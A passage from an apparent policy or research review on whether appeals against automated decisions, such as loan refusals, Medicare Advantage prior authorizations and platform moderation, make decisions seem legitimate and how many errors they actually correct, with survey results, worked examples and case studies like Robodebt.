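If the same thing happens outside the laboratory, it will make scores harder to contest later. A borrower whom the model wrongly rates as unreliable may repay less because she has seen the rating. Her record will then support the model's prediction, and neither she nor a reviewer will find an error. But participants played the game only once, for small sums, and a borrower with a real loan has stronger reasons to repay, including her future credit.

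## How the offer of an appeal changes acceptance

Unlike recourse, an appeal lets an applicant dispute the refusal itself. Everyone who reads the refusal letter sees the offer of an appeal, but only some people take it up, so the offer may affect many more people's opinion of the bank than the appeals themselves do. In several experiments, offering an appeal made decisions seem fairer or more legitimate, but none showed that the offer helped people identify wrong decisions.

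### The wish to be heard

Thibaut and Walker, who began the research on procedural justice, thought the perceived fairness of a process depended on how much control people had. Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, distinguish process control, which is influence over the evidence the decision-maker considers, from outcome control, which is the power to appeal against the decision or change it afterwards. A loan applicant has process control if she can correct her credit file before the bank scores her, and outcome control if she can get a refusal reversed.

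People may want control because it improves their chance of a good result, and also because being listened to makes them feel respected, whatever the result. Researchers can separate these motives by letting people speak when it is too late to change anything. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) cites a 1990 study by Lind, Kanfer and Earley in which even this made people judge the process as fairer. It also cites a 1977 experiment by Folger in which having a say reduced people's sense of injustice although it did not improve their outcome.

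These findings suggest that perceived fairness is weak evidence that a safeguard works, because a hearing can make a decision seem fairer even when it corrects nothing.

The effect probably has limits, since people can come to resent a hearing they recognise as empty. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that reviewers need guaranteed access to the record, authority that the company cannot withdraw, and a visible way to turn their rulings into remedies. Without these, it argues, the public learns from appeals that the process is "a performance". The paper does not measure this effect, but users of real appeals have made similar complaints. In *‘Dysfunctional’ appeals and failures of algorithmic justice in Instagram and TikTok*, Are (2025) studied activists, sex educators and others who had lost posts or accounts. The automated appeals they used had gaps that left room for discrimination.

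Most experiments have instead studied people who have only read the offer of an appeal.

### What an appeal adds to legitimacy

Martin and Waldman (2022), in *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, ran nine online surveys in the United States, each with 384 to 538 people. Participants read up to 30 short descriptions of decisions by a company's computer program, such as whom to hire, which insurance claims to pay or which songs to suggest. They rated their agreement with the statement "This decision is legitimate" on a slider from −100 to +100.

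The descriptions varied at random, but no survey included every detail. Some surveys gave the outcome for the person affected. Some added that the program had partly used the person's race or the day of the week. Others mentioned a safeguard, which could be an appeal to a review board, an annual audit, a professional who oversaw the program, an impact assessment, or a notice that a computer had made the decision.

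The table compares ratings from surveys that mentioned no safeguard with ratings of appealable decisions in otherwise similar surveys. The last column shows how much the average rating of all decisions rose between the same two surveys, whichever safeguard the descriptions mentioned.

| Decision | No safeguard mentioned | With an appeal | Rise | Rise for all decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfavourable outcome | −4.07 | 17.89 | 22.0 | 5.1 |
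| Favourable outcome | 33.23 | 35.83 | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| Used the day of the week | −21.87 | −13.12 | 8.8 | 2.7 |
| Used race | −34.09 | −31.94 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| Used race, unfavourable outcome | −43.59 | −33.17 | 10.4 | 10.8 |
| Used race, favourable outcome | −34.18 | −24.59 | 9.6 | 10.8 |

The offer of an appeal made people much more willing to accept unfavourable decisions but hardly affected their acceptance of favourable ones. Martin and Waldman used "bad outcome" to mean bad for the person, not mistaken. In their hiring example, a grocery store turned an applicant down, and the description didn't indicate whether she would have been good at the job. The result therefore shows that an appeal makes a refusal easier to accept, not that people can tell which refusals are wrong. An appeal may increase acceptance of correct refusals as much as acceptance of wrong ones.

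The size of the effect is also uncertain, because different people took each survey. Ratings were about 12 points higher with an appeal, averaged over favourable and unfavourable outcomes. In the one survey that combined outcomes with safeguards but left out race and the day of the week, an appeal raised ratings by 8.33 points compared with notice alone. The second estimate is better because the same people rated both kinds of decision. The remaining difference of about four points may come from mentioning any safeguard, or from differences between the two groups of participants.

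The evidence is stronger that offering an appeal helps especially when the decision is unfavourable. In the same survey, an unfavourable outcome lowered ratings by about 27 points on average across all the safeguards, but by only 18 when people could appeal.

In a survey that did not state the outcome of the decision, an appeal raised ratings by 4.5 points compared with a notice. It was the only safeguard that the person affected could use. An impact assessment or a professional overseer lowered ratings by about 6.5 points, although Martin and Waldman had expected all the safeguards to help.

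### Bad news and bad decisions

People think less of a process when the outcome is unfavourable, even if the outcome is no evidence of the decision's quality. In *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020), researchers passed or failed participants at random and told them an algorithm had decided. Those who "failed" rated the process about one point less fair on a seven-point scale.

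Agreement with a decision can have a similar influence. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) showed American Facebook users decisions about posts and varied who had supposedly made them. People regarded expert panels as more legitimate than algorithms or juries of users, but whether they agreed with the decision mattered more than who had made it.

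If people rate a system lower just because it refused them, offering an appeal may bring their opinion of a good system closer to what it deserves, but it would also raise their opinion of a bad one.

### What the race result shows

When the program had used race, an appeal did little to raise ratings of the decision. Without a stated outcome, ratings rose by about two points, which may have been chance. When the description also gave the outcome, ratings rose by about ten points, which Martin and Waldman count as a slight but statistically significant improvement. The appeal probably had little to do with this rise, because ratings of all decisions rose by nearly 11 points between those two surveys (last column of the table). Within the later survey, an appeal added only 1.65 points compared with a notice, a difference that could easily be chance.

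The offer of an appeal raised people's opinion of some decisions but not of racist ones. This is the best evidence in these surveys that an appeal does not make people accept whatever a company decides. Respondents seem to have thought that a company should not use race and that the chance to complain afterwards did not excuse it.

But participants read that the program had used race just after they read its decision, so they did not have to discover the fault. Recognising that a stated fault is serious is a different skill from noticing a hidden one, and a real refusal letter is unlikely to mention race. In John-Mathews's loan experiment, where the advice to refused applicants left out the model's use of gender, people criticised the sexist refusal no more often than the other refusal.

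Participants also condemned the use of race when the store hired the applicant. These decisions scored −34.18 without an appeal, even though the applicant may have been the best candidate. Participants were therefore judging the rule, not the accuracy of the result. Their objection is reasonable, but it does not show that they could tell a mistaken refusal from a correct one.

To test that, researchers would need decisions with faults that participants could find but had not been told about. They would offer an appeal to only half the participants and count how many right and wrong decisions each half challenged. The Financial Conduct Authority's credit experiment came close, because it paid people to tell right decisions from wrong ones. But all its participants could challenge a decision, so it compared kinds of explanation and did not measure the effect of offering an appeal.

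### A right to appeal without a sense of influence

An offer of appeal can make a process seem fairer while people still feel they have little say in it. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, asked 267 people to read about Kim, an invented customer who had been refused a loan by a bank for a house or a holiday. Some read that Kim could not contest the decision. Others read that Kim could object and send new information, and the same system would then reconsider the decision. A third group read that Kim could ask a human who had not been involved to make a fresh decision from the information already on file.

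Both kinds of appeal clearly raised ratings of procedural fairness, which averaged answers to seven questions. The largest increase was on the question of whether Kim could get the decision corrected. Part of that increase reflected reading comprehension, because people who learned of an appeal had reason to say that one existed. Average answers to two other questions stayed negative on a scale from −3 to +3.

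| | No appeal | New information, same system | Same information, new human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim had a voice in the process | −1.84 | −0.81 | −0.65 |
| Kim could influence the outcome | −1.69 | −1.21 | −1.30 |

If an applicant's file wrongly included a stranger's default, the first appeal would let her send proof that the debt is not hers, while in the second a new person would review the same false record. Yet participants rated the two about equally for overall procedural fairness. They considered the human review more ethical, which may matter to them for its own sake, but a bank could not have told from the overall ratings which appeal was more likely to correct a mistake.

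Explanations did not change how much an appeal improved procedural fairness, although the usual argument for them is that people need reasons to contest a decision. Yurrita and colleagues calculated that their data were about 13 times as likely if explanations had no such effect as if they had one. An explanation might still have helped Kim write a better appeal, but the experiment didn't require anyone to write one.

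Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020), in *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, studied how people write appeals. In a large online experiment about social media moderation, they compared several appeal designs with no appeal. None of the designs made the automated decisions seem fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or made people feel more in control.

This result conflicts with the loan experiment, and the reason is unclear. Some of the difference may come from the company, since people who already think Facebook does what it wants have little reason to value an appeal to Facebook. Contesting a decision may also have drawn attention to what the appeal could not change. People objected to the decisions, but also to the purpose of moderation, automation and the inconsistency of the whole system, and a reviewer who can only restore a post cannot address most of those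 complaints.

### Acceptance after a chance to change the result

Lee and colleagues let people change an outcome themselves instead of giving them a right to ask for a review. In a laboratory, 71 people in 23 groups divided snacks and drinks to keep. Each person entered how much they wanted each item, and an algorithm from the website Spliddit proposed a division. Participants then saw how the algorithm worked and what everyone had asked for. After that, they could try out other divisions, first alone and then as a group, and agree on a change.

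Only 22 per cent of the groups changed the division, but every group thought it was fair after having the chance to change it. Similarly, in the forecasting experiments, giving people a little control made them much more willing to use a model.

Here, however, some people had a good reason to accept the division, because they had tested it. Seventeen participants said that by trying alternatives they had found that the algorithm's division might be the best available. One saw that every change she made lowered the total. They could test the division because the screen immediately showed how each change would affect everybody. An applicant who reads that she may appeal learns nothing comparable about her refusal.

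Others felt better because discussion showed them why someone wanted an item, or that another person was willing to give one up. All the groups went through the same steps in the same order, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of control from the effect of talking to each other.

The display also discouraged some objections. Eleven people found it hard to go against the algorithm's scores. In one group, a participant wanted to give an item to someone who valued it more and wanted to accept it. After a third participant pointed out how far the giver's score would fall, the group kept the original division. Seven people found it hard to say they were unhappy when their scores were good. Twelve blamed an unsatisfactory result on what people had entered rather than on the algorithm, much as people blamed themselves when a placebo slider did not deliver the feed they had asked for.

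### Whether people want appeals more when errors are common

If people value an appeal because it corrects mistakes, they should value it more when a system makes more mistakes. Wang and colleagues tested this with 1,919 American job seekers, who made eight choices between pairs of imaginary hiring systems that might judge them. Each system wrongly rejected 10, 20 or 30 per cent of qualified applicants. The researchers independently varied whether a human made the decision and whether the system came with an explanation, a bias audit, the option of a human evaluation from the start, or a human review after a rejection.

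Suppose an appeal reverses half of all wrongful rejections. If the system wrongly rejected 10 out of 100 qualified applicants, appeals would reverse 5 of those rejections; if it wrongly rejected 30, they would reverse 15. People who cared only about these reversals should value the appeal about three times as much in the second case.

Participants did not value an appeal much more when systems made more errors. On average, an appeal raised the chance that they chose a system by 15.6 percentage points. If that effect had tripled as errors rose from 10 to 30 per cent, it would have grown from about 8 points to about 23. The researchers' test ruled out a change of more than three points in either direction. Choices between imaginary systems need not exactly match the number of errors an appeal would correct, but that alone cannot explain so large a gap.

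Participants did pay attention to errors. Cutting wrongful rejections from 30 to 10 per cent made them 28.5 percentage points more likely to choose a system, nearly twice the effect of adding an appeal. But they treated accuracy and appeals as separate advantages, so an appeal made an error-prone system more attractive by about as much as it did a fairly good one.

Wang and colleagues think that applicants value an appeal partly for its own sake, perhaps because it treats them as people who deserve an answer. They also mention two explanations that the experiment could not exclude. Applicants may doubt that an employer who makes many mistakes would run a good appeals process, or they may take the offer as a sign that the system is better than its stated error rate suggests. Participants knew only that a review was available, not how often it succeeded, and the appeal required no time or effort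 from them.

When companies can choose whether to offer an appeal, people could reasonably take the offer as a sign that the system works well. A company with a poor system would have more appeals to process and more decisions to reverse, so it might be less willing to offer them. But where the law requires an appeal, as Article 22(3) of the GDPR does for some automated decisions, careful and careless companies have to make the same offer. The right still protects people who use it, but its existence is not a reason to trust the decision more.

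A record of what happens to appeals would be more informative. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* proposes a public register of appeals, their outcomes and any changes to the rules that follow.

### Which kind of review people prefer

In an experiment by Lyons and colleagues (2022), which Wang and colleagues summarise, rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who carried it out. Some participants in the loan experiment about Kim also stressed speed, because a quick answer would let Kim look for money elsewhere. But 75 of the 267 asked for more human involvement, whether or not a human had already overseen the decision.

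How much people care about a human's role may depend on what that role is. In Kim's case, a bank employee checked only the algorithm's low-confidence decisions, and this did not make the process seem fairer. The job seekers, by contrast, preferred systems in which a human made the final decision about as strongly as they preferred the lowest error rate to the highest.

Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023), in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, asked why people usually want a human to review an algorithm's decision. They expected people to see a human as easier to influence and therefore more likely to give them the result they wanted. People with a stronger desire for control over their lives did prefer human review more strongly. Participants also valued contact with the reviewer because it let them influence the decision and ensured that the reviewer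 understood them.

This may help explain why the job seekers valued an appeal about equally at every error rate. If an appeal is a second chance at a favourable result, it is worth having after a correct rejection as well as a mistaken one.

An applicant's influence over a decision can make it more accurate when the applicant has proof that a debt belongs to someone else. But an applicant with a plausible excuse and no evidence would also want a reviewer who can be persuaded.

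## How many errors appeals find and correct

A bank can offer an appeal to everyone it refuses, but this corrects a mistake only when someone appeals and wins. Few people appeal, though a theory from the economics of law explains why those few could be enough.

In *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (1995), Steven Shavell asked why legal systems pay for appeals instead of spending the money on better trials. He argued that people who lose a case often know whether the court got it wrong. If most people who appeal were wronged, the higher court rehears only a small set of cases in which errors are common, and can correct those errors cheaply. He used the same argument to explain why the losing party starts the appeal. If higher judges chose which cases to reopen, they would not know what the loser knows and would have to read many sound decisions to find a bad one.

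The sorting depends on what an appeal costs and what it can win. A person who weighs the two will appeal if

chance of reversal × value of a reversal > cost of appealing

Suppose a reversal is worth €1,000 to a refused loan applicant, and reviewers reverse 80 per cent of wrong refusals and 10 per cent of correct ones. An appeal is worth €800 on average to someone the bank refused wrongly and €100 to someone it refused correctly. If appealing costs €200 in time and fees, only the wrongly refused applicant has reason to appeal.

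Shavell (2006), in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, added that the threat of an appeal makes the first decision better, because judges want to avoid reversals. On that view, a small number of appeals can be a sign of careful decisions. But a first decision-maker who expects somebody else to catch mistakes may take less care.

### What automated decisions change

The theory depends on people knowing they have been wronged. Someone who loses in court has usually heard the evidence and the judge's reasons, while a refused loan applicant has only a letter. Even with a detailed explanation, people often miss errors, especially those in a model's logic.

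An appeal can correct an error only if the reviewer can recognise it, and reviewers seldom can when the error is a wrong prediction about whether someone would have repaid a loan.

Small stakes also weaken the sorting. A person who is certain that a platform wrongly deleted her holiday photo may still decide that an appeal isn't worth her time. Software can make millions of mistakes like this, each of which may be too small for anyone to contest.

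Court appeals can make law as well as correct single cases, and Shavell discusses both roles. A higher court's ruling usually binds the courts below it, so one appeal can settle many later cases. But when a bank's reviewer reverses one refusal, the next applicant is unaffected unless somebody also changes the data or the model. The threat of reversal also works differently, because a scoring model has no reputation to protect. The threat can influence only the organisation that runs the model, and only if reversals have consequences for that organisation.

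Shavell assumed that appeal judges look only at what happened at the trial and infer nothing from the fact that somebody appealed. Edward Schwartz criticised this assumption in *A Comment on The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, and Shavell (1996) defended it in *Reply to a Comment on The Appeals Process*. The assumption matters because, if only wronged people appealed, a judge who knew this could reverse every decision without reviewing the case. But people with weak cases would then have a reason to appeal too, and an appeal would no longer be a sign of an error.

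### An example with 10,000 refusals

The share of errors that appeals correct is the product of two probabilities:

share of errors corrected = P(appeal given an error) × P(reversal given an appeal and an error)

Suppose a bank refuses 10,000 loan applicants, 500 of them wrongly. Appeals come from 10 per cent of the applicants wrongly refused and 2 per cent of those rightly refused. Reviewers reverse 80 per cent of the wrong refusals that reach them and 10 per cent of the right ones.

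| | Refusals | Appeals | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 500 | 50 | 40 |
| Right refusals | 9,500 | 190 | 19 |
| Total | 10,000 | 240 | 59 |

The overturn rate is 59 out of 240, or about 25 per cent. The appeals correct 40 of the 500 errors (8 per cent) and reverse 19 refusals that were right.

Shavell's point about cost holds in this example. One refusal in 20 is wrong, but about one appeal in five concerns a wrong refusal. If reviewers instead picked 240 refusals at random, they would see about 12 wrong ones and correct nine or ten. Appeals find four times as many errors as random checks for the same number of reviews, but they miss 92 per cent of wrong refusals.

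By the measures used for reliance, these applicants can partly tell wrong refusals from right ones (d′ is about 0.8). But they accept refusals so readily that 90 per cent of those wrongly refused do not appeal.

Even if reviewers reversed every wrong refusal that reached them, the share of errors corrected would rise only from 8 to 10 per cent. Most wrong refusals are never appealed, partly because people don't notice the error. Perhaps 100 of the 500 people wrongly refused notice it and 42 of them appeal, while the other 400 appeal at the same 2 per cent rate as people who were correctly refused, which adds eight appeals and gives the 50 in the table. If all 500 noticed and 42 per cent of them appealed, reviewers would correct 168 errors, or about 34 per cent.

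### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

The bank gets 5 per cent of its refusals wrong, but reviewers overturn 25 per cent of the refusals that are appealed, because people who appeal are not a random sample of those refused and reviewers make mistakes too. The table changes one part of the example at a time, except in the last row, which changes two.

| | Wrong refusals | Appeals | Overturn rate | Errors corrected |
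|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 500 | 240 | 25% | 8% |
| Half of the wrongly refused appeal | 500 | 440 | 50% | 40% |
| Reviewers reverse only 20% of the wrong refusals they see | 500 | 240 | 12% | 2% |
| Four times as many errors, and 10% of everyone appeals | 2,000 | 1,000 | 24% | 8% |

When more wrongly refused applicants appeal, the overturn rate doubles, even though the bank's lending decisions are no worse and it corrects five times as many errors. When reviewers become careless, the rate halves, which the bank could present as an improvement. In the last row, the bank makes four times as many errors, but the overturn rate is almost the same.

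### Refusals of medical care in the United States

The largest detailed set of official figures concerns Medicare Advantage. Medicare is the American public health insurance programme for older and some disabled people, and private insurers cover more than half of its members through Medicare Advantage. These insurers require prior authorization, meaning that doctors must get approval before giving certain treatments.

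KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers fully or partly refused 7.7 per cent of requests in 2024, or 4.1 million. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of the refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7 per cent of the appealed refusals. Appeals therefore changed about 9 per cent of all refusals, roughly 380,000, while about 3.6 million refusals were not appealed.

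These figures barely narrow down the error rate. Even if every reversal corrected a mistake and every refusal upheld on appeal was right, the share of refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from 9 per cent, if all the unchallenged refusals were right, to 98 per cent, if they were all wrong. Appeals corrected every error in the first case and fewer than one in ten in the second.

An audit can narrow the range of possible error rates. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department reported that 13 per cent of a sample of requests refused by Medicare Advantage insurers in 2019 had met Medicare's rules and should have been approved. According to KFF, people appealed 7.5 per cent of refusals in 2019, and insurers reversed more than 80 per cent of the refusals that were appealed. The overturn rate was therefore about six times the error rate that the auditors found.

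Appeals reversed about 6 per cent of refusals in 2019. Even if every reversal had corrected an error of the kind the auditors counted, appeals would have corrected only about half of those errors. The real share was probably lower, because some appeals succeed when a doctor supplies a document missing from the original request.

KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) summarises figures from newer inspector general reports on expensive care after a hospital stay. The last column is the share of refusals appealed multiplied by the overturn rate.

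| Care requested | Requests refused | Refusals appealed | Overturn rate | Refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All kinds, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 81% | 9% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |

Appeals reversed a similar share of refusals for skilled nursing and for long-term hospital care. People appealed the hospital refusals twice as often but won a much smaller share of those appeals. Overturn rates count only the refusals that were appealed, so they make skilled nursing refusals look far worse than hospital refusals.

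HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), which covers 19 insurers in June 2024, raises concerns about the 95 per cent figure and about the 82 per cent of refusals that nobody appealed. It concludes that some patients were initially refused care they needed. LeadingAge, an association of care providers that had asked for the investigation, goes further in *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage* and says the initial decisions were often wrong.

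That is plausible, but KFF gives another reason why insurers reverse nearly every refusal that is appealed. If an insurer upholds its refusal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and losing there lowers the plan's star rating, a public measure of quality. When few people appeal, giving way may be cheaper for an insurer than defending its decisions. Becker's Payer Issues' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*, a trade report, says that UnitedHealth, the largest of these insurers, reversed 99.7 per cent of the skilled nursing refusals that were appealed. Reviewers who reverse almost every refusal do little to separate right refusals from wrong ones.

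The same figures suggest that the threat of an appeal may be weak. If an insurer wrongly refuses 100 nursing stays and people appeal at the average rate, it will pay for about 17 of them. It avoids the cost of the other 83, though it may have to pay for longer hospital stays or care at home instead.

The most recent figures come from insurers' own websites. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that the largest Medicare Advantage insurers refused 12 per cent of standard requests in 2025 and reversed 67 per cent of the refusals that people appealed. These figures can't be compared directly with the earlier overturn rate of 81 per cent, because they leave out urgent requests and smaller insurers, and KFF weighted them by enrolment. Insurers also don't have to publish how many appeals they received, so one that reports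 an overturn rate of zero may have rejected every appeal or had none.

None of these figures measures how often an algorithm made the mistake, because insurers use AI to review requests but the official data do not separate automated decisions from human ones. The contractor naviHealth, which UnitedHealth owns, handled half of the skilled nursing requests that HHS OIG examined. It refused 14 per cent of them, compared with 11 per cent for insurers that handled requests themselves, and insurers reversed 97 per cent of its refusals on appeal. NaviHealth is known for an algorithm that predicts how long a patient will need care, but UnitedHealth has denied that the algorithm decides who gets admitted, so the 97 per cent does not measure the algorithm's accuracy.

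### Content decisions in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act lets people challenge a platform's decisions about their posts and accounts, first with the platform and then with an independent body. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms in two years and that the platforms reversed 30 per cent of them.

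Few courts could have handled even a fraction of the almost 50 million reversals. The Commission's announcement omits the total number of decisions, which is needed to calculate the share that people appealed, and the number that were automated. Large platforms remove a great deal of content automatically. The Act requires them to tell users when they do so and forbids them to decide appeals by automated means alone.

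The independent bodies handle far fewer cases. In the first half of 2025 they reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52 per cent of those they closed. The European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* explains that users usually pay little or nothing, and that platforms must engage in good faith but don't have to follow the ruling.

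An overturn rate can include decisions made without seeing the disputed content, as figures from one of these bodies show. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) says the centre received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, of which about 12,400 were eligible. By the end of that period it had made 10,285 decisions. It upheld the platform's decision in 1,193 cases and overturned it in 1,714 after looking at the content. In the other 7,378, or 72 per cent, the platform sent no content, so the centre decided for the user by default.

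The overturn rate is 88 per cent if the default decisions count as reversals and 59 per cent, the figure the centre emphasises, if they are excluded. The rate also depends on what users complained about.

| Complaint | Eligible disputes | Content reviewed | Overturned after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform suspended an account | More than 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| Platform removed content | About 2,000 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
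| Platform left up harmful content | Nearly 5,000 | More than 2,100 | 63% |

People who had lost an account benefited least from the process. The centre examined the content and ruled in their favour in only about one in a hundred eligible disputes. Platforms often said they could not find the post behind the suspension, or sent something of little use, such as the user's profile description.

Default decisions also remove the sorting that Shavell relied on. A user who broke the rules gets the same ruling as one whom the platform suspended by mistake, so a win is not evidence of who was right. A win may also have no effect, since platforms do not consistently tell the centre whether they have carried out its decisions. For these disputes, the formula for corrected errors needs a third factor, the probability that a platform acts on the ruling.

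The centre's figures group disputes by platform and policy, and do not show whether software or a person made the original decision. The centre judges whether a platform followed its own rules, taking human rights into account, so it can count a removal as correct even when the rule behind it is bad. The Commission says that 99 per cent of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced platforms' own terms.

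### Who appeals and who does not

People say they would appeal far more often than official figures suggest they do. In *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm*, Treyger, Taylor and colleagues (2023) asked 5,000 Americans about imagined decisions, including a clearly mistaken refusal of unemployment benefits. Among those who found the refusal unfair, 87 per cent said they would probably complain or appeal if an AI had made it, and 80 per cent if a human had.

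Medicare Advantage patients and their doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of refusals in 2024. This figure is only roughly comparable with the survey's, because many of those patients may have thought the refusal was fair, and the survey concerned benefits rather than medical care. But survey participants also read a story that made the mistake obvious, and they only had to say that they would appeal.

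People seem to appeal more often when more is at stake. They appealed 36 per cent of refusals of long-term hospital care (for which Medicare pays an average of $43,000 per stay), 31 per cent for rehabilitation ($24,000) and 18 per cent for skilled nursing ($16,000). The theory predicts this if appealing is about equally hard in each case. However, patients who need long-term hospital care also tend to be in a hospital already, where staff may know how to appeal.

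Help from professionals may explain other differences too. A doctor can appeal for a Medicare patient, but few loan applicants have anyone to appeal for them. The people Yurrita and colleagues interviewed wanted such help from officials and outsiders such as legal advisers. At Appeals Centre Europe, disputes reached their highest monthly total in March 2026, partly because user groups had become active.

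Insurers' procedures probably also affect how often patients appeal. In 2024, Medicare Advantage patients appealed 1.6 per cent of refusals at Kaiser and 19.9 per cent at CVS. Kaiser runs most of its own hospitals, so its doctors may settle disagreements before they become refusals. The figures can't show whether Kaiser's patients had fewer reasons to appeal or found it harder to do so.

These official figures also don't break appeals down by income, education or health, so they cannot show which patients go without a correction. HHS OIG did find that insurers refused skilled nursing care to nursing home residents 40 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for everyone else. Many residents are frail, so they probably find it no easier than other patients to appeal a refusal.

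When one group appeals more often than another, it is left with fewer uncorrected errors, even if reviewers treat everyone alike. Suppose half of the 500 wrongly refused loan applicants have a university degree. Of the 250 graduates, 15 per cent appeal, compared with 5 per cent of the 250 others. If reviewers reverse 80 per cent of the wrong refusals appealed in each group, about 30 graduates and 10 others get their refusals reversed. The appeals process therefore leaves about 220 graduates and 240 others wrongly refused.

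### Robodebt and the appeals that changed nothing

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, a fault continued long after people had successfully appealed against it. The scheme began in 2015 and used simple arithmetic, not machine learning. Software compared the income that welfare recipients had reported each fortnight with their yearly income in tax records. If the two did not match and the person did not send payslips or other proof, the software spread the yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights and calculated a debt.

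Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. Averaging her A$26,000 over the whole year would give A$1,000 a fortnight, so the software would treat her as having hidden A$13,000 while she was earning nothing.

In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that averaging alone did not prove a debt. Other rulings against the method followed. The government did not appeal them to the tribunal's higher level, which published its decisions. The lower level's rulings stayed unpublished, so other people with the same kind of debt had little chance of learning about them.

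Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, and the government cancelled it before the court could rule on the method. The government did not concede that such a debt was unlawful until November 2019, in a case brought by Deanna Amato. It stopped relying on averaging alone that month, 32 months after Carney's ruling. In 2020 it announced refunds of A$721 million for about 470,000 debts.

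Carney's ruling met all the conditions of Shavell's theory. A wronged person appealed, and a competent reviewer recognised the error and reversed the decision. But correcting individual debts did not stop the software from producing more incorrect ones, and each person whose debt was withdrawn lost a reason to keep fighting. In 2023, a royal commission criticised the government for failing to act on the tribunal's rulings.

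### Whether appeals lead to repairs

A single appeal can correct many errors if the bank looks for the cause of the mistake. Suppose 300 of the bank's 500 wrong refusals come from one faulty data supplier. At the rates in the example, appeals would correct about 24 of those 300. If the bank traced one of those 24 to the supplier and rechecked every refusal that used the supplier's data, it could correct all 300, including those of people who never suspected a mistake.

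The official reports contain little evidence of repairs like this. HHS OIG recommended that the agency that runs Medicare find out why first reviews of skilled nursing requests fail so often, and act on what it finds. The agency did not clearly accept or reject the recommendation. Until now it has collected totals for each insurer's contract, which don't show which kind of care or which contractor the reversals come from. In 2026 it began a pilot to collect more detail, which it expects to require from all plans in 2027.

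Appeals Centre Europe says its decisions are starting to reveal recurring faults in moderation. It disagreed with platforms in 70 per cent of the cases it reviewed in which they had left up content reported as hate speech, and it has shared its findings with European regulators. Its decisions have also led to individual corrections. For example, TikTok carried out a decision about a Romanian user's account after the centre found that the user's post had not broken TikTok's hate speech rules. Neither example shows that a platform changed how it makes decisions.

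An organisation can also improve its appeal figures while leaving most of its errors uncorrected. A bank could train a model to predict which customers will appeal and check only their refusals more carefully. If it corrected all 50 wrong refusals that would have led to appeals, the number of appeals would fall from 240 to 190 and the overturn rate from 25 to 10 per cent, but the other 450 wrong refusals would stand.

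To learn about those 450, the bank would have to review refusals that nobody had appealed. In the original example, a random sample of 400 of these would contain about 18 wrong refusals. If the reviewers could recognise the errors, the bank would learn more about its error rate from this sample than from all 240 appeals.

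## Whether human reviewers catch the AI's mistakes

Experiments and field studies suggest that reviewers catch an AI's mistakes unreliably, and that much depends on the information in front of them.

### At the reviewer's desk

If the applicant with a stranger's default in her credit file appeals, the bank's reviewer sees the model's score, the credit file and perhaps a letter from her. The file supports the score because the model used the same file, so only a letter from her would contradict them.

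Reviewers may have little time for each case. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawyers at the main trial court in Los Angeles spend about four minutes on each debt case. They have to check more than a dozen legal requirements, and the files in the study averaged about 55 pages.

A reversal also tends to take more work than a confirmation. *Reviewing the Reviewer* (2026) describes 27 appeals by users of an online marketplace. Reviewers took an average of 4.89 investigative steps when they overturned a decision and 2.00 when they did not. The overturned cases may have been more complicated, but a reviewer with a long queue has a reason to stop early. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's labels and were less likely to correct a wrong one when doing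 so took extra effort.

A wrong refusal can therefore survive an appeal in three ways:

share of appealed errors reversed = P(evidence of the error reaches the reviewer) × P(she notices it) × P(she acts on it)

If each probability is 80 per cent, she reverses only about half of the wrong refusals. For her to reverse 80 per cent, as the bank's reviewers did in the example with 10,000 refusals, each probability would have to be about 93 per cent.

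### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a machine's output and look less carefully at other evidence. It can lead to errors of omission, when a reviewer misses a problem because the system raised no alert, and errors of commission, when she follows wrong advice despite evidence against it.

Reviewers can also override a system that is right. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

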